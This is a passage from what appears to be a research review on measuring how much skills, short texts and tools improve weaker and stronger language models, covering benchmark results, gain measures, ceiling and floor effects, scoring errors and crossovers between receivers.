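A skill's author may also leave out steps that a strong model takes without being asked. To test this explanation, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, took public skills that already helped a strong model, such as Anthropic's skill for spreadsheet files, and gave them unchanged to weaker ones. Their other tasks were data analysis (DABench) and questions about old US Treasury documents (OfficeQA). The two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, gained between 1.3 and 8.5 points from the original skills. The weaker receivers did worse with them than with no skill in six of eight cases:

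| Receiver | Tasks | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OfficeQA | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OfficeQA | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DABench | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
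| GPT-5.4-mini | DABench | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest baseline in the table, 15.5% on spreadsheets, and its 10-point gain there was the largest from an original skill. On data analysis, the same model started at 74.7% and lost 6 points.

To find the steps that weak models leave out, Lan and colleagues compare a strong and a weak model's runs on the same task. A language model converts each run into a list of steps and gives each step a general role (setup, execution, validation, recovery, output or other) and a tag that names the specific action. An algorithm then lines up the two lists in order, with the smallest possible total penalty. An unmatched step adds 1 to the penalty. A matched pair adds nothing if both the role and the tag agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the tag agrees and 1 if neither does.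 Dividing the total penalty by the combined number of steps in the two lists gives a distance between 0 and 1.

Suppose the strong model sets up, inspects the sheet, edits it, checks the result and saves the file, while the weak model only sets up, edits and saves. Three steps match exactly and two are unmatched, so the distance is 2/8, or 0.25.

Language models then look for gaps that recur across up to 20 training tasks and edit the skill to close them. The weak model tries the tasks again with the edited skill, and the cycle repeats for up to six rounds. Lan and colleagues keep the version that scores best on 30 validation tasks. In one round, they found that an earlier edit had got GPT-4.1-mini to recalculate a workbook after changing it, but the model often stopped there without checking the relevant cells. In one run it checked row 4 instead of row 3 and accepted the result. The next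 edit required it to reopen the file and check specific cells.

The adapted skills beat both the original skill and no skill in all eight cases, so the receivers that lost performance with the original skills were not too weak to benefit from any skill. The benefit varied widely, though. On OfficeQA, GPT-4.1-mini answered only one more question out of 70 with the adapted skill than with none.

Supplying omitted steps may explain only part of the improvement. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% with the spreadsheet skill adapted for GPT-5.4-mini, up from 67.5% with the original. This 13.8-point gain was slightly larger than GPT-5.4-mini's own gain of 12 points. Lan and colleagues suggest that strong models also take the unstated steps inconsistently. The adapted skill may also suit the benchmark better, since its detailed rules for schedule grids, summary blocks and sheets that hold example results probably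 reflect the training tasks.

Taking the same kinds of steps as a strong model was not enough either. On spreadsheets, the original skill cut the distance between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 from 0.227 to 0.111, but GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell by 8.5 points. Distance and pass rate also both fell in three other cases. The distance depends only on the step labels, so a run that checks the wrong cells can look the same as one that checks the right ones.

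### Larger samples of receivers

SkillsBench, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, covers more receivers and gives them all the same expert-written skills. All 18 combinations of model and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and skills) improved. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points, from 16.0% to 20.1%, which fits the idea that some receivers are too weak to use help. But MiniMax M2.7 started at 18.1% and gained 16.8 points.

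GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest baseline, 51.5%, and gained 15.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, another of the stronger receivers, started at 41.1% and gained 7.1. The six model-harness combinations with the lowest baselines gained 17.2 points on average, the middle six gained 19.2 and the top six gained 13.4. Receivers in the middle therefore had at most a small advantage, and the correlation between baseline and gain is close to zero (−0.03). Even the strongest receiver failed almost half the tasks without help, so SkillsBench can't show what happens when a receiver has little room left to improve.

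The gain differed between harnesses even when the baseline was nearly the same. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 42.1% of tasks alone in OpenHands and 43.0% in Claude Code, but it gained 11.1 points in OpenHands and 18.2 in Claude Code.

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published its own runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, with many newer models. It lists gains for only ten of its 36 entries, in descending order, so these may be the ten largest. They range from 17.6 to 25.4 points, with no clear trend across baselines of roughly 19% to 45%. Vals AI measured a gain of 21.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, while Li and colleagues had measured 13.6 for the same pairing. Since two measurements of one receiver can differ by more than 7 points, the exact position of any single model is weak evidence for the shape of a window.

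BenchFlow, which maintains the benchmark's official leaderboard, excludes trials that time out from its scores. If a skill leads a slow receiver into a procedure too long to finish in time, that harm would not appear in the score.

In a simpler setting, even the weakest receivers gained. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models skills for workplace tasks and let each model respond only once, without tools or retries. All 13 improved overall. Qwen3.5-9B gained 3.0 points from a baseline of 15.7%, the small Gemma 4 E4B gained 4.6 points from 19.4%, and GPT-5.4 gained 2.5 points from 47.6%. The weakest models may have benefited because a receiver that responds only once has no long procedure to carry out.

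These gains are somewhat inflated, however, because each skill had a human-written and a model-written version, and Belikova and colleagues report the gain from whichever did better. On data-science tasks, the human-written skills lowered the scores of both small models, while the model-written ones raised them.

### One sentence of help for a very small model

A receiver much smaller than the model helping it can still benefit from a short text. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the larger Qwen3-4B wrote one sentence of background knowledge and was instructed not to give the answer. The sentence raised the small model's accuracy from 35.5% to 43.0% on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and by 4.9 to 11.0 points on three other tests. On engineering questions, however, it lowered accuracy by about 1%.

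The small model still used only part of what the larger one knew. Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% on MMLU-Redux by itself, so the text closed about a fifth of the gap between them. Fu and colleagues also trained a connector that passed the larger model's internal state directly to the smaller one, and the best version raised the small model's score to 62.8%. The small model could therefore give many more correct answers than it gave with the text. However, the connector may have carried the larger model's answer as well as its background knowledge, so the result doesn't cleanly measure what the text left out.

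When Qwen3-0.6B wrote the background sentence for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of almost the same size, the receiver's accuracy fell from 38.4% to 32.1%. When the roles were reversed, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 41.0%. The two models were about equally capable, with baselines only 3 points apart, and the experiment does not show whether the opposite results came from the sentences or from how the receivers used them.

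### When the help is a tool

The gain from help rises most clearly with capability in *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where the help was a tool for searching the literature rather than an artefact. In the experiment, 28 models proposed research hypotheses, which other models scored from 1 to 10. Each model got a fixed list of papers on the topic in one condition, and only the topic's name and the search tool in the other.

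Replacing the list with the tool lowered the average score of the weakest quarter of models by 0.18 and raised the averages of the next three quarters by 0.29, 0.49 and 0.76. The correlation between a model's score with the list and its gain from the tool was 0.69. Random error is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because a model that scored too high with the list by luck would appear to gain less from the tool. There was no sign that the strongest models were too strong to benefit, but their scores were still well below 10.

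To benefit from the tool, a model had to choose what to search for, write valid commands and decide when to stop. Mo and colleagues tested how much the papers themselves mattered by giving each model a fixed list of the papers its own searches had found. The average score was then only 0.08 higher than with the original list, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A fixed list is much closer to an artefact than a search tool is. The steep rise in benefit with capability is therefore evidence about using tools over several steps and may not apply to reading a finished explanation or reasoning trace.

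### Four reasons a weak receiver fails

A weak receiver may lack knowledge that the artefact assumes, be unable to handle enough text, fail to follow the instructions, or answer in a format that the scoring software rejects. Any of these problems could cause a low baseline, and they need different remedies.

When a receiver lacks knowledge, help can be very useful if the artefact supplies that knowledge and useless if it doesn't. In SkillsBench, receivers without skills solved similar shares of natural-science tasks (42.0%) and mathematics tasks (45.7%), but skills added 28.8 points in natural science and only 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to specialised procedures that models rarely meet in training. Lan and colleagues found that weak models could largely recover from missing steps once the skill spelled them out, but that failures were hard to repair when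 the model lacked an ability the skill required. GPT-4.1-mini may have lacked such an ability on OfficeQA, since it stayed at 18.6% with the adapted skill while GPT-5.4 scored 57.1% with the original.

A receiver can't use text that doesn't fit in its context window. Lan and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their OfficeQA test because the documents often exceeded the models' limit of 262,144 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Long texts can also hurt performance well below that limit. In SkillsBench, compact skills added 19.0 points and the most comprehensive ones only 0.7, though the long and short skills belonged to different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Xie and colleagues' test on a code benchmark is better evidence, because Qwen3.5-9B was tested on the same steps each time and did far worse with the sender's full context than with a short message.

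Length can't explain every failure, though, since Huang and colleagues' skills were at most 3,000 characters long and still lowered a quarter of the scores. The quality of the help also matters. On the longest documents in one of Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-0.6B gained nothing from a 0.5-billion-parameter sender's text but gained 7.8 points from the 4-billion-parameter sender's text.

Following instructions can go wrong at several stages. The receiver might never open the skill, but Li and colleagues checked the records and found that this was usually not the problem. It might follow only part of the skill, as GPT-4.1-mini did when it recalculated a workbook and skipped the check. Or it might follow the skill faithfully and do worse than if it had ignored it. Li and colleagues found that skills lowered performance on 13 of 87 tasks. Some of these skills had needlessly heavy procedures,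 some displaced a better method the model would otherwise have used, and some led the model to software it couldn't debug.

Output format can make a capable model look very weak. Qwen3-4B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored only 1.0% on MMLU-Redux, far below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-choice test. Fu and colleagues attribute this to its tendency not to follow instructions. The background text it generated still raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 35.5% to 43.9%, so its own score greatly understated its knowledge. If such a model were the receiver, an artefact that happened to show the required answer format could produce a huge gain without providing any information about the questions.

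Experimenters can test for these causes by changing one thing at a time. Adding a reminder of the answer format to both conditions, with and without the artefact, removes gains that come only from formatting. Shortening the artefact while keeping its content tests whether length is a problem. Spelling out every step tests whether the receiver was leaving steps out. If the receiver still fails, the records of its attempts can show whether it tried the steps and got them wrong.

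### What baseline accuracy predicts

A receiver's baseline accuracy limits how much it can gain, but these experiments barely tested that limit. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro on ALFWorld, nearly every receiver had room to gain at least 18 points.

Below that limit, a receiver's baseline accuracy poorly predicts how much it gains, or even whether help raises or lowers its score. Across Huang and colleagues' six receivers, the correlation between baseline and average gain is 0.77 on software repair, 0.65 on spreadsheets and 0.32 on ALFWorld, but −0.36 on function calling and −0.67 on web search. Six receivers are too few to make any one of these correlations reliable, but together they don't support a single curve for predicting a receiver's gain from its baseline.

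The baseline also depends on the setup in which the model runs. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 37.2% of the spreadsheet tasks without skills and gained 6.6 points on average when given skills from three of the senders. In Codex, a harness that lets it work with tools interactively, it solved 53.5% without skills and gained only 0.7 points on average from the same three senders' skills. It still had more than 46 points left to gain, so a lack of headroom can't explain the smaller improvement.

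A receiver's average gain can be positive even when its scores don't distinguish good artefacts from bad ones. Huang and colleagues tested whether scores depended on which sender had written the spreadsheet skill, and for five of six receivers they clearly did. For the sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, scores varied less between senders than between repeated runs with the same skill (p = 0.52), even though its average gain in the main experiment was positive. An experimenter who used that receiver to compare senders would mostly be measuring noise. Running a small trial first, with repeated runs on a few artefacts already known to differ in quality, would reveal the problem.

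## Correcting scores for ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a receiver has so little room to improve that even very good artefacts produce small gains. A floor effect occurs when a receiver fails nearly every task with or without help, so useful and useless artefacts get the same score. Several formulas are meant to put gains from different baselines on one scale, but they can give different results for which receiver benefited more, and none can recover a difference that the test did not record.

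### Two receivers and three measures

Suppose an artefact raises receiver X from 20% to 44% and receiver Y from 90% to 96%. With p for baseline accuracy and a for aided accuracy, three common measures give:

| Measure | Formula | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw gain | a − p | 24 points | 6 points |
| Normalised gain | (a − p)/(1 − p) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds gain | ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[p/(1 − p)] | 1.15 | 0.98 |

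The artefact helped X four times as much as Y by raw gain, but only half as much by normalised gain. X is slightly ahead by log-odds gain, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds (successes per failure) increase. X's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.79, a factor of 3.1, and Y's rise from 9 to 24, a factor of 2.7.

Which measure of gain to use depends on the question. Raw gain measures how many more tasks the receiver will complete. Normalised gain is the net share of failures that the artefact removed, which matters more when each remaining error has serious consequences. Log-odds gain is useful if help moves receivers by similar amounts on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit. That assumption needs checking.

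### Dividing by the headroom

Normalised gain is best known from physics teaching. In *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, Hake (1998) compared 62 mechanics courses whose 6,542 students took a test before and after. Classes that started higher had smaller raw gains (correlation −0.49), but normalised gain had almost no relation to the starting score (0.02). Hake concluded that normalised gain allowed a consistent comparison of classes with very different starting points.

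In later data, normalised gain did correlate with starting score. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of 0.43 across 89 science and mathematics courses, compared with 0.11 for raw gain, and concluded that normalised gain favours groups that start high. Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, attributed the correlation to other differences between students, while *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (2024) traced it to measurement error in the tests. The correlation alone can't show whether the measure is biased, because students who start with more knowledge may really learn more.

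The same ambiguity affects skills. Li and colleagues report both measures for their 18 combinations of model and harness. Raw gain was almost uncorrelated with baseline accuracy, while normalised gain had a correlation of 0.32 with it. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest receiver, the correlations were −0.33 for raw gain and 0.10 for normalised gain. Whether strong receivers seem to benefit more or less than weak ones therefore depends on the measure and on whether that one model is included. The top receiver also depends on the measure. GLM 5.1 had the largest raw gain, 25.7 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI had the largest normalised gain, because its gain of 24.8 points came from a slightly higher baseline.

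Normalised gain also becomes unstable near the ceiling. A fall from 98% to 96% gives −1.0, while a fall from 20% to 0% gives only −0.25. Marx and Cummings proposed dividing losses by the largest possible loss instead, which turns the −1.0 into −0.02. But the reverse change, from 96% to 98%, still counts as +0.50, so equal gains and losses do not cancel. *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006) showed that averaging students' individual normalised gains generally gives a different result from using the class averages. For a single receiver, it is safer to calculate the measure once from its total accuracy than to average it over tasks, many of which may have no headroom.

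It is tempting to read normalised gain as a repair rate, but the two are equal only when there is no harm. Dellwo (2010), in *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change*, derived the relation for students, and it also follows from dividing the gain identity by the headroom:

normalised gain = r − h × p/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 0.25 for X and 9 for Y. If the artefact spoils 2% of each receiver's correct answers, X's repair rate is 30.5%, close to its normalised gain of 0.30, but Y's is 78%, well above its 0.60. Dellwo proposes calling one course better than another only if it has both more repairs and less weighted harm, and otherwise treating the two as not comparable. This rule is strict, but reporting the two rates separately gives readers the same information and lets them decide how much harm to accept.

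### From log-odds to item response models

Log-odds gain treats successes and failures symmetrically, so a rise from 4% to 10% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 96%. It is infinite if aided accuracy reaches 100%. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to each count. The gain is still very sensitive to single answers when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If Y had solved 97 of 100 tasks with the artefact instead of 96, its log-odds gain would be 1.28, ahead of X's 1.15. Guessing on multiple-choice tests also distorts the gain, because it keeps accuracy well above zero even for a receiver that knows nothing.

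A less obvious failure comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an artefact raises a receiver's log-odds of success by 2 on every task. Half the tasks are so easy that its accuracy rises from 95.3% to 99.3%, and half are so hard that it rises from 0.7% to 4.7%. Overall accuracy rises from 48% to 52%, a log-odds gain of only 0.16. Every task is close to the ceiling or the floor, but the overall scores don't show this because they are near 50%.

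Item response models address this by estimating the difficulty of each task. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies to language models:

log-odds that receiver m solves task i = θₘ + βᵢ

Here θₘ is the receiver's ability and βᵢ is how easy the task is. An experimenter can estimate the receiver's ability with and without the artefact and take the difference as the gain. In the example of easy and hard tasks, that difference would be 2. If all tasks were equally difficult, the difference would equal the ordinary log-odds gain.

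*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) did this with human receivers. It analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people, who worked first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Modelling each person with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted held-out answers better than using a single ability. After allowing for question difficulty, the estimated average gain was 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Letting each person's benefit vary with question difficulty did not improve the predictions. This gives some support to treating help as a fixed shift for each person on the log-odds scale, though the help in this study came from a conversation rather than a fixed artefact.

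The method makes strong assumptions. The Rasch model implies that a more able receiver has a better chance on every task. So does the common two-parameter version, which multiplies ability by a task-specific number for how sharply the task separates weak from strong receivers. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* adds a term for models that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. An artefact such as a worked solution may also make one problem trivial and leave another as hard as before, so a single change in ability describes its effect poorly. Estimating task difficulties also takes many receivers or repeated runs, and a receiver that solves everything has no finite ability estimate unless the analyst adds prior assumptions.

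### When a correction can change a ranking

When one receiver attempts one fixed set of tasks, raw gain, normalised gain and log-odds gain all rank artefacts in the same order as aided accuracy a, because the receiver's baseline accuracy p is the same for every artefact. Raw gain subtracts p from a, normalised gain also divides by the positive constant 1 − p, and log-odds gain subtracts a constant from ln[a/(1 − a)], which rises with a. The choice of measure can change the order only when an experimenter mixes receivers or task sets, for example by averaging gains over a panel of receivers or by comparing artefacts tested on different tasks.

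Measures that use more than total accuracy are an exception. In the running example, the worked solutions repaired 20 failures and spoiled 5 successes. A second set that repaired 24 and spoiled 12 would have a higher repair rate but a smaller gain, 12 points instead of 15. A two-parameter item response model can also distinguish between artefacts with equal aided accuracy, because it weights some tasks more than others. *Position* (2025) makes this point about models and warns that such an ability estimate is a different quantity from accuracy.

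Rescaling cannot make up for a shortage of tasks that show a difference. Suppose one artefact repairs half of a receiver's failures and another repairs three quarters, and neither causes new failures. At a baseline of 50%, aided accuracies are 75% and 87.5%. With 100 tasks and independent runs, the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 5.4 points. At a baseline of 96%, aided accuracies are 98% and 99%, and the 1-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points. Normalising multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 25, to 25 and 43 points. At the 96% baseline, the experimenter would need about 15 times as many tasks to distinguish the artefacts as well as at the 50% baseline.

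### Using more than right and wrong answers

Censored-score models try to estimate what scores would have been without the limit. They suit graded scores, such as marks out of 10 for each task. Suppose the receiver's work would deserve 8 without help, 11 with one artefact and 13 with another. A test that stops at 10 records the same gain of 2 for both artefacts. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, treat a maximum score as evidence only that the underlying score is at least that high. They assume that the underlying scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and use the scores below the maximum to estimate its mean. Their model also accounts for the correlation between a person's before and after scores.

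A censored-score model extrapolates from the scores that did not reach the limit, so it cannot rank two artefacts that both produce perfect marks on every task. It also assumes that some performances were better than the top score could record. If 10 means that the work is complete and correct, a higher underlying score may be meaningless. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* found that simple censored-score models did not correct for these effects when measuring change between two measurements, and that multilevel ones did so only under specific assumptions. It recommends using an instrument without these effects where possible.

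Another option is to score the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the right answer. If an artefact raises that probability from 60% to 90%, the receiver's most likely answer stays the same and accuracy may not change, but the score rises by 0.41. This can reveal differences at both the ceiling and the floor. It can also change how artefacts rank for a single receiver, because raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% raises the score by 2.3, compared with 0.81 for a rise from 40% to 90%, even though the first change would probably never produce a correct answer.

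The method requires access to the receiver's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide, and it works best with short answers that have one accepted wording. If the receiver reasons before answering, the probability it then gives the answer may depend mostly on that reasoning. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a way to decide whether a continuous score is worth using, by dividing the spread of scores between models by the random variation in one model's score over its last training checkpoints. For artefacts, the equivalent is the spread of scores between artefacts divided by the variation between repeated runs.

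Successful attempts may also differ in ways that accuracy misses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model to compare how pairs of models had solved tasks that both got right, then used those comparisons to predict the models' ability on harder tasks. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a weak baseline, which gave every model the same average ability. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat this baseline in four of ten periods. The experiment ranked models, and it is an open question whether similar comparisons of one receiver's attempts could rank artefacts.

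### Choosing tasks with room for improvement

A gain of zero can mean that a model already succeeds without help or that it fails even with help. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still needed particular skills. Among their 844 validated tasks, each written for a different skill, Qwen3.6-27B got full marks on 82 with and without the skill, and no marks on 18 with or without it. The gain was zero in all 100 cases. More runs would not separate the two groups by gain, but their baseline scores do, so a gain needs to be reported with its baseline.

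The best remedy is to choose tasks that leave room for improvement before comparing artefacts. In a pilot, the receiver attempts candidate tasks several times without help, and the experimenter keeps those of medium difficulty. Wang and colleagues used a similar filter, replacing any task on which the receiver alone passed more than half the checks and dropping the skill if the replacement was also too easy. This removed 859 of 3,000 skills. When they wrote unfiltered tasks for 115 of the dropped skills, the receiver met their threshold for not needing the skill in 69.6% of cases, compared with 40.4% for the skills they had kept. A filtered test distinguishes better between artefacts, but its average gain overstates how much help the receiver needs on ordinary work. Li and colleagues' benchmark has a related bias, because they rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions.

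A receiver panel needs tasks that span a range of difficulty, since a task of medium difficulty for one receiver may be trivial for another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects different tasks for each model to match its ability, then places the results on a common item response scale. To measure gains this way, the experimenter would still have to give each receiver the same tasks in every condition. New tasks are also more informative than repeated runs of old ones. In Wang and colleagues' data, the reliability of the gain was 0.80 across repeated runs of one task but only 0.15 across two tasks for the same skill.

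Where harder tasks are not available, showing the receiver only part of each artefact can keep aided accuracy below the ceiling, and it also guards against copying. In the running case, the receiver might see only the first third of each worked solution. However, solutions with their useful steps early would then score higher, so the test would measure something slightly different from the value of the whole text.

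All-or-nothing scoring can also create a floor. Wang and colleagues also wrote tasks for the skills in Li and colleagues' benchmark. On 28 of the 59 tasks that passed their validity checks, no run met every requirement, so the measured gain was zero. Yet on the requirements that tested the skill's content, the receiver averaged 55.5% without help, and the skill raised its score. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found a similar effect across models. With partial credit, every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points, but under strict scoring the gains rose steeply with baseline performance (correlations of 0.95 and 0.97). A weak receiver that seems unable to use help may therefore be improving without completing the task. Strict scoring is still appropriate where unfinished work has no value, so it makes sense to report both strict and partial-credit scores.

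### The bias from testing only past failures

An experimenter may try to avoid the ceiling by keeping only the tasks that a receiver failed. This exaggerates the artefact's benefit if the tasks are chosen from a single attempt. Suppose a receiver always solves 50 of 100 tasks, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the remaining 10. On its first attempt it fails about 30 tasks, including the 10 it never solves. If it tries those 30 again without the artefact, it will still solve about 10 of them, which looks like a repair rate of 33%.

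This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move towards the average on a second measurement. It also affects harm rates. Of the 70 tasks that the receiver first solved, it will fail about 10 on a second attempt, an apparent harm rate of 14%. False repairs and false harms cancel in the total gain over all 100 tasks, but not in the separate repair and harm rates or in a test limited to past failures.

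The remedy is to select the tasks with one run and then make two new runs on them, one with the artefact and one without it. If the receiver solves 21 of the 30 selected tasks with the artefact and 10 without it, the gain is 11 out of 30, or 37 percentage points. Comparing with the first run, in which the receiver failed all 30, would give a gain of 70 points. Repeating both new runs several times makes the estimate more precise and shows which tasks the receiver fails consistently. Those tasks give a cleaner estimate of the repair rate.

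Grouping by baseline score causes the same problem. *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing* showed this with simulated students whose two test scores had a correlation of 0.6 and whose true average never changed. The lowest-scoring quarter improved markedly and the highest-scoring quarter got worse. With that correlation, a student who starts 10 points below average will move 4 points closer to it, on average, by chance alone. Similarly, a receiver with an unlucky baseline run will seem weaker than it is, and its gain will seem larger. Using one baseline run to group receivers and another to calculate their gains avoids this.

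### False floors

A false floor occurs when the scoring software marks correct answers wrong because of their format. This probably made Qwen3-4B-Base look so weak. Suppose the original receiver in the running case still solves 60 problems but writes only half of those answers in the required form. Its recorded baseline is 30%. If the worked solutions show the format and the receiver copies it, its score rises to 60%, a gain of 30 points even though its answers are no better. Normalised gain makes this increase look even more meaningful because it divides the gain by headroom that includes the 30 points lost to formatting.

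Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large such effects can be in models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one science test, the base model often wrote its answer in a sentence, while the trained model put it in the box that the scoring software looked for. The software reported a gain of 30.6 points, but the gain was only 9.8 points when Lyu re-scored the same outputs with a program that accepted either form. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests, 82% of the reported gain disappeared after re-scoring, and a separate check using language models to read the responses gave a figure of 77%. Almost none of the gain disappeared for a larger pair trained with another method, so experimenters have to check each receiver. Lyu studied the effects of training and did not test artefacts in the prompt.

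False floors are especially likely to make small receivers look weak, though size is not a reliable guide. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the software could not read 97.6% of answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM on a science test but read every answer from the 9-billion-parameter version. On MMLU-Pro, however, it could not read 47.4% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 26.0% from the 1-billion-parameter version.

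Before changing anything else, an experimenter can re-score the stored outputs from both conditions with one program that accepts every clear statement of an answer. The experimenter should keep unreadable answers in the total, since dropping them could remove the hardest tasks, and report their share in each condition. *FAER* (2026) required in advance that its software read at least 90% of answers, but in a pilot with four versions of a model, it read only 72% to 88%. Of the 26 failures, 25 were complete responses in an unexpected format, and one had hit the length limit. The repair changed both the prompt and the software. Testing each change separately shows how much of a higher score comes from reading answers better and how much from prompting the model differently.

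A high reading rate doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes software that took the last number in a response as the answer. It found a number almost every time, but often the number was an intermediate result. Another test in the paper cut off the model's reasoning after 512 tokens and guessed the answer from the truncated text. With reasoning turned off, a higher length limit, and software that read only the marked answer, scores were close to the ceiling, and the remaining 1-point difference between the models was noise.

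## When weak and strong receivers need different artefacts

Correcting a gain for a ceiling or floor does not change the order of artefacts for a single receiver. The order can still be reversed for another receiver, and then which artefact is more useful depends on which receiver will read it.

### What counts as a crossover

Suppose an expert writes a terse note on a kind of task, and someone else writes a step-by-step guide to the same tasks. An experimenter gives both to a weak and a strong receiver and measures these gains, in percentage points:

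| | Weak receiver | Strong receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terse expert note | +2 | +8 |
| Step-by-step guide | +15 | +3 |
| Guide minus note | +13 | −5 |

This is a crossover because the last row changes sign. If the guide had given the strong receiver 9 points instead of 3, it would have been the better choice for both receivers, by 13 points for the weak one and 1 point for the strong one. The receivers would still have benefited by different amounts but would not have needed different artefacts. The uneven gains from a single skill in Huang and colleagues' fixed-skill replay are this kind of difference in size.

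The distinction matters because differences in size depend on the scale, but the signs in the last row do not. Averaging over receivers can hide a crossover. The guide averages 9 points and the note 5, even though the note is the better choice for the strong receiver.

An artefact that helps one receiver and harms another also produces a crossover, with no artefact at all as the alternative.

Crossovers can easily arise by chance. If two artefacts were equally good for both receivers, independent random errors would make the two receivers score higher with different artefacts in half of all experiments. With 100 tasks, independent runs and accuracies near 50%, the difference in accuracy between two artefacts has a standard error of about 7 points, so the strong receiver's 5-point higher score with the note could easily be noise.

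### The same pattern in human learning

Educational psychologists have looked for crossovers since the 1950s. Lee Cronbach argued in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1957) that researchers should study which treatments suit which people, instead of looking for the best treatment on average. When the effect of a teaching method depends on a characteristic of the learner, psychologists call it an aptitude–treatment interaction.

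Slava Kalyuga and colleagues later described a case much like the note and the guide. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), they taught trade apprentices with either worked examples or problems to solve. Beginners learned more from worked examples, but this advantage disappeared as the apprentices gained experience, and eventually reversed. Kalyuga calls this the expertise reversal effect. He argues that detailed guidance gives beginners knowledge they lack, while experts have to work to reconcile it with what they already know.

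*A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 5,924 participants, found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and learners with more knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4. Not every aptitude–treatment interaction, where the effect of a teaching method depends on the learner, has held up as well. Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the field in 1977 and found none well enough confirmed to guide teaching directly.

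### When crossovers are impossible

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that rules out some crossovers for ideal readers. Suppose one signal identifies the correct one of two options 90% of the time. A second signal copies the first but reverses it at random a quarter of the time, so it is correct 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. Anyone with the first signal can produce the second by adding the same random reversals, so they can do anything that someone with the second can do. An ideal Bayesian decision-maker, who draws the best possible conclusion from any evidence, therefore never does better with the noisier signal, whatever their goals or prior beliefs. Conversely, if neither signal is a noisier version of the other, each is better for some decision.

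Deleting passages counts as adding noise in this sense. If the expert note were the guide with most of its text removed, an ideal reader would do no better with the note than with the guide, because they could skip the same passages in the guide. An artefact also could not harm an ideal reader, who could always ignore it.

Even ideal readers can benefit most from different texts if each text contains something the other lacks. The note might mention a rare exception that even the strong receiver doesn't know, while the guide covers basics that only the weak receiver needs. An experimenter can test this explanation by giving the strong receiver both texts. If it does as well as with the note alone, content missing from the guide could explain why the note helps it more. If it does worse, the guide is interfering, which could not happen with an ideal reader.

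### Information that a receiver cannot use

Xie and colleagues prove that a complete message can still be unusable. In a small version of their construction, the full context contains a number from 0 to 7 and some irrelevant detail. The right action is A for numbers below 4 and B for the rest. The receiver can only compare the number it sees with a cut-off. With the full context, it puts the cut-off between 3 and 4 and makes no mistakes.

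The message drops the irrelevant detail and renumbers the cases, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 2, 4 and 6, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 become 1, 3, 5 and 7. It keeps everything relevant, because every even number now means A and every odd number means B. But the best cut-off still gets 3 of the 8 cases wrong, and as the list of numbers gets longer, its error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

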